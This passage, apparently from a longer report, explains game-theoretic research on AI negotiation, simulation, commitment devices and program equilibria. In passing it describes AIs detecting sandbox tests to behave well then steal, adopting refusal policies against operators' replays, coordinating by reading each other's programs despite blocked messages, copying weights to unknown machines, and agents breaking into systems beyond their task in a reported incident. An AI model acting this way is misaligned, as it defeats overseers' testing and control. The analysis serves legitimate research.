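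An operator who holds an AI's checkpoint can rehearse a negotiation against copies of that AI instead of guessing what it will accept. Suppose the operator wants the AI to do a job worth 1 and offers computing time for the AI's own project in return. The operator doesn't know the AI's reservation price, the least it would accept, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

If the operator can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, w, the AI accepts with probability w, and the operator then keeps 1 − w. The operator's average gain is w(1 − w), which is greatest when w is 1/2. At that offer, the operator gains 1/4 on average and the AI gains 1/8, but half the time the AI refuses and a worthwhile deal is lost.

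With a checkpoint, the operator can offer 1/2, note the answer, restore the AI and try again. If the AI accepted 1/2, the operator tries 1/4 next, and if it refused, 3/4. Each replay halves the range of possible reservation prices, so seven replays locate the AI's price to within 0.01. The AI doesn't remember the earlier offers, so it answers each as though it were the first. The operator then restores it once more and offers just over its reservation price. Every worthwhile deal goes through, and the operator gets the whole gain, 1/2 on average.

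Besides different prices, the operator can test different arguments, flattery or false deadlines, and keep only the run that went best. If the AI's answers are partly random, even repeating the same words will help. An AI with a 1% chance of making a foolish concession in each replay has a 63% chance of making it at least once in 100 independent replays.

### A policy of refusal

All this assumes the AI answers sincerely, but an AI that expects replays can choose its answers with them in mind. An AI with a reservation price of 0.3 could refuse every offer below 0.8 in every run. However often the operator replays the negotiation, 0.8 will be the lowest offer the AI accepts. If the operator has no alternative, it does best to offer 0.8 and keep 0.2. An AI that refused everything below 0.99, whatever its reservation price, would get almost the whole gain.

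| | Operator's average gain | AI's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| One offer, sincere answer | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Replays, sincere answers | 1/2 | close to 0 |
| Replays, AI refuses anything below 0.99 | close to 0 | close to 1/2 |

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) proved a general version of this in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. In their games, one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what the other is about to do. If a subsidy makes the cost of simulating negative, that player will always simulate and then choose the best response. The simulated player then in effect moves first and can't take the move back.

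That position can be an advantage. The next table contains the payoffs from one of their examples, with an operator as the player who can simulate an AI. Each cell lists the operator's payoff first.

| | AI chooses left | AI chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator chooses up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Operator chooses down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for the AI whatever the operator does. The operator expects this and chooses down, which gives the operator 2 and the AI 1. If the operator always simulates the AI first, the AI does better by choosing right. The operator sees this and chooses up, which gives it 1 instead of 0, and the AI gets 2. Being able to simulate the AI therefore reduces the operator's payoff from 2 to 1.

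In the negotiation over the job, an AI may find it hard to keep to its policy. If its reservation price is 0.3, refusing an offer of 0.7 in a real negotiation means giving up 0.4. But if the operator runs nine trials for every real negotiation, the chance that this one is real is only one in ten, and accepting in a trial would lower the real offer. That gives an AI a reason to refuse if it cares about the final result. An AI that cares only about its own run has no such reason, because its answer makes no difference to it in a trial and it is better off accepting in a real negotiation.

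The operator could also respond by using a different model, or by committing never to give the AI more than 0.5, in which case an AI that holds out for 0.8 gets nothing. A developer who noticed the AI's policy could train it to drop that policy. An operator who controls the weights as well as the checkpoints can do the same, but one who only rents the AI has to accept its policy as it is.

### Looking before trusting

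Kovařík and colleagues found that in zero-sum games, only the player who can simulate the other benefits from the simulation. When the obstacle to a deal is a lack of trust, both sides can gain. In their main example, Alice must decide whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the company is honest, each side makes $25,000. If it cheats, she loses her savings and the company takes $150,000, which is her savings plus all the profit. Without simulation, she expects the company to cheat and refuses.

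Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. Always paying for the test would not be stable, because once the company was reliably honest, she would save the fee and trust it blindly, and the company would then be tempted to cheat. In the equilibrium with trade, the company cheats 7% of the time, and Alice tests the AI five times in six and trusts it blindly the rest of the time. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If the test costs only $1,000, she doesn't test more often, but the company cheats only 1% of the time. (There is also an equilibrium in which she expects the company to cheat, doesn't bother to test the AI, and walks away.)

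The result depends on the AI being unable to tell whether it is in the sandbox, or unable to act on that knowledge. An AI that could do both would behave well in the sandbox and steal the money later, like the investment bot in Berker and colleagues' example.

The effect of simulation also depends on who controls the AI's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies simulations that reveal only the probabilities of an AI's actions. In a similar trust game, an honest deal earns each side $20,000, and Alice loses $100,000 if the AI cheats. A company planning to submit an honest AI could do better with one that is honest just over 83% of the time, because once Alice has paid for the simulation, trusting this AI is still slightly better for her than walking away. But her expected profit would not cover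 the cost of the simulation, so she won't simulate in the first place, and the deal collapses.

If simulation is cheap, both sides can still profit when Alice has the option of trusting the AI partially, which brings both sides less profit than full trust but exposes her to a smaller theft. She prefers partial trust if the AI is honest less than about 88% of the time. Since the company earns less from partial trust, it has a reason to keep its AI at least that honest. More simply, an operator who sets the AI's random seed can run it with the seed it will use in the real deal and see exactly what it will do.

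### Proof of forgetting

Because a checkpoint restores an AI without its later memories, an agreement can include forgetting. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) examines what players could gain if they could forget chosen information and let others know they had done so. People can't do this, and even an AI's promise to forget is hard to trust if somebody may have kept a copy. Schlegel and Sun suggest using a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware can give outsiders cryptographic proof of which program is running inside. They report that this kind of protection slows the work by no more than 7% on one generation of Nvidia chips.

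The first application is to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in the sale of information. Suppose a firm is selling a secret industrial process, and the buyer thinks it is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. If the process is good, the seller can earn 6 by using it itself. The buyer will pay at most 5 without inspecting the process, so a seller with a good one won't sell. But after inspecting it, the buyer would know the secret and no longer need to pay. The buyer could instead send an AI into a sealed environment to read the secret and either buy it for 8 or forget it. If the process is good, the buyer and seller each gain 2 from the sale, and if it isn't, the buyer loses nothing.

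The same hardware could let an operator give up the ability to replay a negotiation. Schlegel and Sun describe one-time programs, which can run only once and then delete their secrets. In the negotiation over the job, an operator gets almost nothing if the AI has a policy of refusing, but would get 1/4 on average if it could convince the AI that there would be only one offer. This may be difficult, because an operator who controls everything an AI sees could show it a forged proof, perhaps in a trial run to test whether the AI would believe it. The proof would be more reliable if somebody outside the operator's control checked it on the AI's behalf.

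Attackers have also extracted secrets from sealed hardware by measuring how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Schlegel and Sun note that forgetting past offers might bring deals sooner, because a party that forgets them can't hold out to protect a reputation for stubbornness. But *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) uses a different kind of forgetting to explain why deals come late. Its bargainers don't remember their own past actions or know the date, as may happen in an organisation whose members share goals but communicate badly. An AI that restarts from a checkpoint without a clock or a record of earlier offers would be in a similar position.

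### Who holds the files

Each of these effects depends on who controls the hardware and the saved checkpoints. Developers and their customers normally control both today, so humans start with most of the advantages. Those advantages would shift to an AI system if it copied its weights to machines its operators didn't know about.

A negotiation can sometimes be replayed without a saved checkpoint. A customer who haggles with a shop's sales AI can open 20 separate chats, all starting from the same state, and accept the best offer. Like a restored checkpoint, the AI in each chat has no memory of the other attempts, so the shop can prevent this by giving it a record of each customer's earlier chats.

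Operators who held a superintelligence's only checkpoint could replay negotiations with it too. The superintelligence would probably be better than a human-level system at recognising a trial run and choosing a policy for it, although a human-level system could follow the reasoning behind a policy of refusal. A population of copies gives the human side more chances to experiment. Even if the operators have no saved state of the copy they are negotiating with, they can make the same offer to another copy first.

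## What do the theorems about commitment prove?

The last advantage listed under Skalse's post was the ability to make credible pre-commitments. This ability matters most for AI systems with different goals, because a team is equivalent to a single player only if its members have identical payoffs. Several theorems show that players with conflicting goals can also cooperate fully if they can bind themselves in the right way. These theorems are the natural support for the claim that a population with mixed goals could act as one player, but most of them don't establish which outcome the players will reach.

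The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1956 that a player can gain by giving up some of its options. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) illustrates this with two people who want to spend an evening together but disagree about where to go. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B goes to the boxing | B goes to the concert |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to the boxing** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to the concert** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

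If A commits to the boxing first and B knows it, B does best to go along, and A gets 3. B likewise gets 3 by committing first. A player can commit by handing the decision to an agent whose instructions nobody can change, and a computer program could be such an agent.

An unconditional commitment doesn't help in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which two AI systems had each cut a corner and could report the other. If A commits to staying silent, B reports and gets 4 instead of 3. A needs to commit to staying silent on the condition that B does too. A shop makes a conditional commitment when it promises to match any competitor's price, and so does anyone who signs a contract that takes effect only if the other party signs.

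### Promises that contradict each other

Conditional promises can fail to determine what anyone will do. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

Promises can also be consistent with more than one outcome, so they don't determine which one happens. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives an example in which two people each promise to go on holiday if the other goes and to stay at home if the other stays. Both promises are kept if both people go or if both stay. If one of them instead promises to do the opposite of the other, no outcome is consistent with both promises.

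If the promises don't settle on an outcome, Bastianello and Ismail give everyone the worst possible payoff. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment instead of the resulting action. An advertisement must then specify a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place. It can promise to match the price printed in the competitor's advertisement, because that price can be read directly. It can promise to undercut the competitor only if it also specifies what price applies when the competitor makes the same promise.

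### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a model in which each player submits a program to play for it. Each program receives the other program's text and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different one.

The two AI systems that cut corners could each submit a program that keeps silent if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise reports. If both do, the texts match, both programs keep silent, and each system gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program reports and B gets at most 1. Neither system can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The reasoning isn't circular, because each program only compares two texts and doesn't need to work out what the other will do.

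This also avoids the dispute about whether exact copies should cooperate. Submitting a different program causes the other program to act differently, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to submit the matching program if the other player will submit it too.

Two programs that always report are also an equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against a program that always reports. The ability to commit therefore adds a good equilibrium to the game without removing the bad one.

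### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues proved a more general result. They call each player's commitment a device, a rule that selects the player's action according to which device the other player has chosen. For any game with two players and a finite number of actions, they showed that there is one set of voluntary devices with which the players can reach every pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions, each in some Nash equilibrium of the game in which they choose devices. The first condition is that some joint plan can produce the payoffs, possibly with the help of a shared random draw. The second is that each player gets at least its maxmin value (the most it can guarantee itself).

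"Voluntary" means that a player can always decline to make a conditional commitment. For every action, there is a neutral device that takes it unconditionally, and the other player's device responds the same way to every neutral device. So no player has to join a deal or reveal an uncommitted move in advance.

Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it. In a repeated game, players can cooperate because each can punish the other later. With commitment devices, players can cooperate even if they meet only once.

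In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, each spouse in a divorce can represent themselves, hire a tough lawyer who is always aggressive, or hire a flexible lawyer who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than any other option, whatever the other spouse does. Each lawyer must be able to recognise the other's type, but the two don't have to be identical.

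Kalai and colleagues set out to show what is mathematically possible and left open which commitment devices could exist in practice. Whether anyone can read or bind a real AI model reliably enough is an empirical question.

### Fight or relinquish

In another of their games, two players both want a prize worth 10. If one fights for it and the other gives it up, the fighter gets the whole prize. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give it up, neither gets anything.

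| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **A relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so without commitments both fight. Each can guarantee itself 2 by fighting. No cell gives both players more than 2, and they can't take turns because they play only once, so they can both do better only by drawing lots.

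The devices in the proof let the players draw lots without trusting anyone to run the draw. Each player submits a proposed lottery, along with a random number between 0 and 1 and a fallback action. If both propose the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part of the sum, and use the result as the draw. Otherwise, both players take their fallback actions.

Suppose both propose that A gets the prize if the result is below 0.5 and B gets it otherwise. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, they add up to 1.3, so the result is 0.3 and A wins. Neither player can rig the draw, because the other's random number makes every result equally likely. Each gets 5 on average. If B proposes a different lottery or doesn't take part, A fights and B gets at most 2.

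The commitment works only if B can't break it after losing the draw, because B must then give up the prize for nothing when it could still get 2 by fighting.

The players can change the odds to divide the 10 in any way that leaves each with at least 2, so A can get anything from 2 to 8. But the theorem also covers wasteful outcomes, such as 3 each, or the original fight, which leaves each with 2. If one player simply fights, the other can't do better than to fight too, however many devices are available.

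A single player controlling both sides would never fight, because it could have one side relinquish and collect a total of 10 every time. Two separate players with perfect commitment devices may get a total of 10, 4, or anything in between. The theorem therefore shows only that they can act as one player.

The shared draw accounts for much of the possible gain. Tennenholtz's original theorem covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently. In fight-or-relinquish, players who randomise independently and receive equal payoffs do best when each fights with probability 5/8, which gives each an average of 3⅛. Kalai and colleagues report the same figure for a slightly more complicated version of the game.

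They also suggest a way for players to hold a random draw in public, without secret devices, which AI systems could do easily. Each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can tell which, since factorising such a number is practically impossible, but the player can later prove it by revealing the factors. The contract gives the prize to one player if both products have the same number of prime factors, and to the other if they don't.

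### More than two players

The theorem is about two players. Kalai and colleagues add that the same technique extends to any number of players if they can correlate their punishment of anyone who deviates. This condition matters because players who must all match an opponent's choice succeed far less often without a shared coin flip, as in the game of left and right.

A larger group can also have more bad equilibria. Under Bastianello and Ismail's rule that contradictory promises give everyone the worst payoff, every outcome of a game with four or more players can be an equilibrium, even one that is terrible for all of them. The players can make promises that would contradict one another in every other case, so no player can reach a different outcome by changing only its own promise. For three players, Bastianello and Ismail prove that at least one equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning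 that no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

### Cooperation between programs that differ

Two programs that cooperate only with identical programs will defect against each other if their programmers wrote the same rule in slightly different words. Copies of an AI model could have the same problem, because a software update or one extra line in a prompt would make them differ. If the programs compared only the weights, they would not detect a prompt that told one copy to cheat.

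One remedy is to have each program look for a proof of what the other will do. A program known as FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, under which a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of X, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make X true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X, and both programs find a proof and cooperate. In 2019, Andrew Critch published a version of this result for programs that can search for proofs only up to a limited length.

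Two FairBots can cooperate even if their code is quite different. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Even much simpler programs have been hard to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs could read each other's code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

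Another remedy is to simulate the other program instead of reasoning about it. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. If both players submit this program, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of ending it by cooperating, so the chain has 20 programs on average. Every earlier program then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate.

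In the dilemma of the two AI systems, a system that always reports against this program gets 4 in the 5% of cases where the program stays silent unconditionally, and 1 otherwise. It averages 1.15, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating. The method works on programs that nobody can interpret. But like Alice's sandbox test, it fails if the program being tested can detect that it is in a simulation.

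### What simulation can't enforce

Cooper and colleagues show that one simulation isn't always enough, even with two players. In one of their examples, a sender has $3 and can keep it or send it to a receiver. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the receiver either returns $4 (fair) or keeps everything (greedy). When the sender's program simulates the receiver once and sends the money only if the simulated receiver is fair, the receiver does best by being greedy a quarter of the time. This earns it $2.25 on average, instead of the $2 it would get by always being fair. If the program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if the receiver is fair in both, any chance of being greedy lowers the receiver's average.

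With three players, Oesterheld's method may never finish. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the chance that the process ever ends is less than 6%.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having all the programs use a shared sequence of random numbers to decide how many levels of simulation to run, so they all stop at the same depth. These programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its guaranteed minimum, for any number of players. They also need to store and reuse results, because the expected running time could otherwise be infinite.

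Without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't enforce every deal. Cooper and colleagues prove this with a game about three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. But if two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third one does.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. The other two simulate it, and each detects the defection at most three-quarters of the time. Because their random numbers are independent, both detect it and hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, and one lawyer can't stop a defector. The first pirate therefore averages 10.75, which is better than cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

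Programs that compare texts could enforce cooperation among the pirates, because they would detect any change to the first pirate's program. Players who want cooperation to survive differences in wording therefore lose some deals unless they share a source of random numbers. Copies of an AI model may share one through their seeds, as in the team games.

Simulation works almost as well without shared randomness in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. The dilemma of the two AI systems is a game of this kind, since reporting always raises a system's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3. The effects aren't separate in the pirates' game, because a lawyer is useful only if somebody else hires one too.

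### When the players have secrets

The theorems described so far assume that everyone knows the payoffs. In 2013, the economist Françoise Forges extended the commitment folk theorem to players with private information, but only for deals in which nobody would gain by lying about that information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) shows that this restriction is unnecessary if players can prove what they know and make the disclosure conditional.

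The main example is about two countries on the brink of war. In a version with illustrative numbers, country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1, and country 2 can accept or fight. Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win the territory with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so its expected payoff from war is 0.6 or 0.2. Country 1 believes there is a 60% chance that the army is strong. If it offers 0.6, country 2 will accept either way, and country 1 keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, only a weak country 2 will accept, but country 1 gets 0.44 on average. It therefore makes the low offer, and there is a war whenever country 2 is strong.

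A strong country 2 could invite inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would then offer 0.6 and attack the weak point. If country 2 lost another 0.3 in the attack, it would end up with 0.3, so it refuses the inspection and fights.

Conditional disclosure prevents the war. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and not to attack the weak point. Country 2 then gets 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, while country 1 gets 0.46 on average. Country 1 and both types of country 2 do better than before. Without proof, a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and demand 0.7, so Forges's theorem doesn't cover this deal.

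DiGiovanni and Clifton also identify cases in which simpler tools are enough. If country 2 had no weak point, it would always prove its strength when it had a strong army, so country 1 could infer that a refusal meant weakness. The same would be true if inspectors could assess the army without seeing the weak point. Conditional disclosure is necessary when a player can't prove the useful fact without revealing a dangerous one. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems may often be in this position, because an AI might have to hand over its code or all its weights to prove anything about itself, and the recipient might then find ways to exploit it.

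The theorem about teams relied on identical payoffs to keep members honest. AI systems with different goals can still pool their information if they can prove what they know, bind themselves before they disclose it, and agree on a deal.

Commitments can even replace messages. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two people must meet at a buried treasure to dig it up. It is equally likely to be at A's home, at B's home, or at a third place, and each person knows only whether it is at their own home. Without communicating, they can succeed at most two-thirds of the time. Now suppose each can choose between two devices. The stubborn device always stays at its owner's home. The flexible device goes to the other person's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is flexible. If each person chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at their own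 home and the flexible one otherwise, they always meet at the treasure. An operator who blocks messages between AI systems but lets them read each other's programs may therefore not have isolated them.

### Incompatible demands

Players who can commit still have to choose among many possible deals. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two would probably sign the same contract if they could talk first, even if nothing they said was binding. But talking may not be enough if each wants a different contract.

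*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which AI assistants arrange a meeting for two people, A and B. In the first time slot, A gets a payoff of 3 and B gets 1. In the second, A gets 1 and B gets 3. In the third, each gets 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

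Suppose each person expects the other's program to demand its owner's favourite slot but give way to a program that never budges. Each then does best to submit a program that never budges. The programs choose different slots, and both people get nothing. Each choice was reasonable given what the person expected, but the expectations were wrong. A Nash equilibrium rules out wrong expectations by definition, so folk theorems don't show how often they occur.

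The first player to commit may also have an advantage, as in the choice between boxing and a concert. Writers on AI call the contest to commit first a commitment race. Suppose A and B must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to commit to their favourite event now or wait. If only one commits, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both commit, they go to different events and get 0. If both wait, they toss a coin and get 2 each on average. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits half the time. They then get 1.5 each on average, or 3 in total, while a single agent controlling both players would get 4.

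Exact copies that expect each other to make the same choice would both wait, because waiting is the best policy if both follow it. Systems without that expectation have a reason to commit quickly, and a fast one could bind itself before a person had finished reading the proposal. Kalai and colleagues' model leaves out such races because the players choose their commitment devices at the same time.

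Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy, which they called a safe Pareto improvement. The players change their instructions so that everybody is at least as well off as before, whatever would otherwise have happened. For example, two parties that would have fought over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting it as the war would have, and both would avoid the damage of fighting.

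DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that can renegotiate. The programs compute the outcome of their original instructions. If it is wasteful, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept, and they choose one that is on both lists. If the lists don't overlap, they follow their original instructions. In the scheduling example, they could at least replace the missed meeting with the third slot, which gives each person 1 instead of 0.

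DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, a player never lowers its expected payoff by being willing to renegotiate up to a certain point. If both players are willing, each gets at least the lowest payoff it would have in any Pareto-efficient outcome. The main assumption is that each player is certain the other won't punish it for this willingness. That seems reasonable in many cases, but a player that wanted a reputation for never compromising might well punish the other for being willing to renegotiate.

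The guarantee can be very weak. In the scheduling example, it gives each person only 1, for a total of 2, although either of the first two slots would produce a total of 4. In fight-or-relinquish, one Pareto-efficient outcome gives A the whole prize and another gives it to B, so each player's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 0. This is less than the 2 each gets by fighting, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a fight. The players might still agree on a fair lottery, but they would have to settle the odds themselves.

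*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) identifies the equilibria that a fixed collection of programs can sustain, then separately examines which of these a population reaches as the more successful programs spread. A claim about how AI systems would behave depends more on which equilibrium they reach than on which equilibria are possible.

### Can a protocol guarantee efficiency?

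Xiong argues that the right procedure for making commitments can rule out the inefficient outcomes. In each round, the players take turns announcing what they will commit to, and then vote on the whole package. The package becomes binding if everyone accepts it. Otherwise, they go on to the next round, and if the last round fails, they play the game without commitments.

The argument relies on every player being able to veto a package and wait for the next round, so an extra round can't make anyone worse off. Xiong shows that as long as the expected result is inefficient, an extra round also improves it. With finitely many outcomes, the improvements can't continue forever, so with enough rounds the players reach a Pareto-efficient outcome.

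This result depends on strong assumptions. A planner enforces the procedure and can punish anyone who breaks a commitment by imposing an outcome worse for everybody than any ordinary one. All proposals and votes are public, and every player foresees how every later round would go. For the result to hold in every equilibrium, whenever one player is indifferent between two outcomes, all the others must be too. Without that condition, Xiong proves only that some equilibrium is efficient.

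The basic version also covers only games in which players move in turn and see every earlier move. It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma or fight-or-relinquish, because both players choose at once. For such games, Xiong's stronger result requires the planner to punish all the players if they fail to agree by the last round, even though nobody has broken a promise.

Fight-or-relinquish also fails the condition about indifference. A gets 0 whether it relinquishes while B fights or both relinquish, but B gets 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. More importantly, Xiong's definition compares only the outcomes that are already in the game. Unless a coin toss is one of them, fighting for 2 each counts as efficient, because every alternative leaves at least one player with nothing. Xiong's protocol could therefore work as intended and still produce a total of 4, where a single owner would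 get 10.

The procedure may also be impractical for a large population. Xiong's proof uses one more round than there are possible outcomes. With two options per player, that is at most five rounds for two players but could be more than a billion for 30, and any player could veto every package. Fewer rounds might be enough in practice. Xiong also cites a 2017 result by Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz that a different class of procedures can secure efficiency for two players but not for four or more.

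A population of AI systems would also need somebody to act as the planner. If people had that role, they could refuse to enforce agreements directed against them. If the AI systems set up their own enforcer, it would need the power to impose a terrible outcome on every member. Such an enforcer would already be close to a singleton, so using Xiong's result to explain the population's unity would assume much of that unity.

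## How far do present AI systems coordinate and keep commitments?

The theorems about commitment assume that players can read one another's programs and that nobody can change a program after submitting it. Present AI models meet neither condition. Anyone who has a model's weights can inspect them, but people can't yet use them to work out what the model will do, and the model's owner can retrain it at any time. AI systems can still cooperate without binding themselves, as more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

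### Reading a neural network

In a program equilibrium, each program has to learn something useful from the other's text. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why this is impractical when the programs are neural networks. Feeding one network's weights into another would take far too much computing power, and it isn't clear how the second network should interpret so many unlabelled numbers.

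Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. A network consists of layers of units called neurons. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep all their connections, the list of weights changes but the network behaves exactly as before. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. A program that cooperates only with weights identical to its own would not cooperate with a network that had the same neurons in a different order.

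Models with the same weights don't necessarily behave the same way either, because their behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. In preliminary tests after the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task. The rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the simpler prompts OpenAI uses in research.

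Even a complete check of an AI's weights, prompt and software describes the AI only at the time of the check. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all use of the model behind most of the incident, and it locked the weights away. If an instance of that model had promised to do something in August, it couldn't have done it. An employer can dismiss a person who has made a promise, but an AI's owner can also retrain the AI to behave differently.

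### Programs that language models can read

A language model could avoid the problem of unreadable weights by writing a short, ordinary program to play on its behalf. Other language models can read the program, even if it is worded differently from their own programs. According to Lin and colleagues, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, was the first paper to use language models this way. It mostly relied on prompting models to reason about each other's code in simple games.

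Lin and colleagues added a procedure for improving the programs. One player's program stays fixed while a language model reads it and writes a program to play against it. The language model receives the new program's score in the game and the results of tests that show whether the code runs properly, then uses this feedback to revise the program. The procedure then repeats for the other player's program. Lin and colleagues report that the method solved several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a game in which agents move around a grid and gather food together.

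Coordination games are fairly easy tests of commitment, because players gain by coordinating their choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, there can be program equilibria in which both players report each other and others in which both stay silent, so the result of such a procedure could depend on which program it starts with.

A language model can also misread a program. No method can reliably work out what every possible program will do, and a model might be misled by a comment that misdescribes the code. More importantly, a program binds the AI that wrote it only if something enforces the result. Researchers do this in experiments by running the programs and awarding the points, but elsewhere the AI could submit a cooperative program and then do something else, unless the program itself controls whatever is at stake.

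### What hardware, deposits and contracts can bind

Trusted hardware, such as the sealed environments that could prove an AI had forgotten something, could also prevent secret changes to an AI. If the proof covers the weights, prompt and random seed, another party can confirm that it is dealing with the same AI it examined earlier. But nobody can tell from the weights how the AI will behave in future, so the other party has to rely on tests. If an AI breaks its commitments in one situation out of 10,000, 1,000 random tests will miss this about 90% of the time. The hardware also can't make the owner keep the machine running.

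A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly so that no single one can alter it. It can hold money and pay it out under conditions the parties have agreed. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reviews how such commitments worked when large sums depended on them. Most of these researchers worked for blockchain organisations and recommend the technology, but many of their examples are of ways it can go wrong.

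They distinguish two ways to make sure that a party keeps its commitments. One is a cryptographic proof that a particular network produced a particular answer. In 2023, such proofs were possible for networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and took 10 to 20 times as long as running the network alone. The methods have probably improved since then, but the leading models are far larger than GPT-2. Each proof also covers only a single answer, so later answers need proofs of their own.

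The other way is to watch for cheating and punish it, which most real systems did because it was cheaper. In the dilemma of the two AI systems that cut corners, a system always gains 1 by reporting. If each had first handed over a deposit that it would lose by reporting, any deposit above 1 would keep both silent. If the contract detected only one betrayal in ten, the deposit would have to be above 10. A deposit large enough to deter cheating in ordinary dealings may therefore be far too small when a rare opportunity offers a much larger gain. Sun and colleagues mention a case in which someone exploited such a mismatch, causing a $20 million loss.

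Whoever runs the system can also take advantage of it. Suppose an AI's program is ready to pay up to 10 for something that costs 8. The operator of the computer that processes the order can see this, buy the item for 8, and sell it to the AI for 10. An intermediary that checks weights for several AI systems could accept a bribe to misreport them, and none of the others could prove it. Even perfectly secure commitments can be unfair. In one experiment that Sun and colleagues cite, an agent that could propose contracts learned to keep nearly all the gains for itself.

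| Tool | What it can secure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Which weights, prompt and seed an AI is using | What the AI will do in new situations, and whether its owner keeps it running |
| Cryptographic proof | That a certain network produced a certain answer | Later answers, and whether the input was true |
| Deposit or escrow | Money or files that a party has handed over | Betrayals that gain more than the deposit is worth |
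| Smart contract | Payments between accounts | Events outside the blockchain, and who is behind each account |

The last gap in the table matters more for AI systems than for people. Sun and colleagues point out that checking identities is impractical because software can easily appear under many names. A single AI could therefore cast a thousand votes under a contract that gives each party one.

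In escrow, a neutral party holds something until both sides have done their part. Holding a copy of an AI's weights this way would ensure that the original version survives, but it wouldn't stop the owner from using a retrained version instead.

These tools mainly help owners make promises about their AI systems. The risk of losing a deposit deters an AI only if the AI cares about the money, and today the money usually belongs to its owner. An AI that controlled funds and hardware could use the tools for its own purposes, but most present systems don't, so the commitment theorems describe what AI systems could do later better than what they can do now.

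### A message board that nobody had planned

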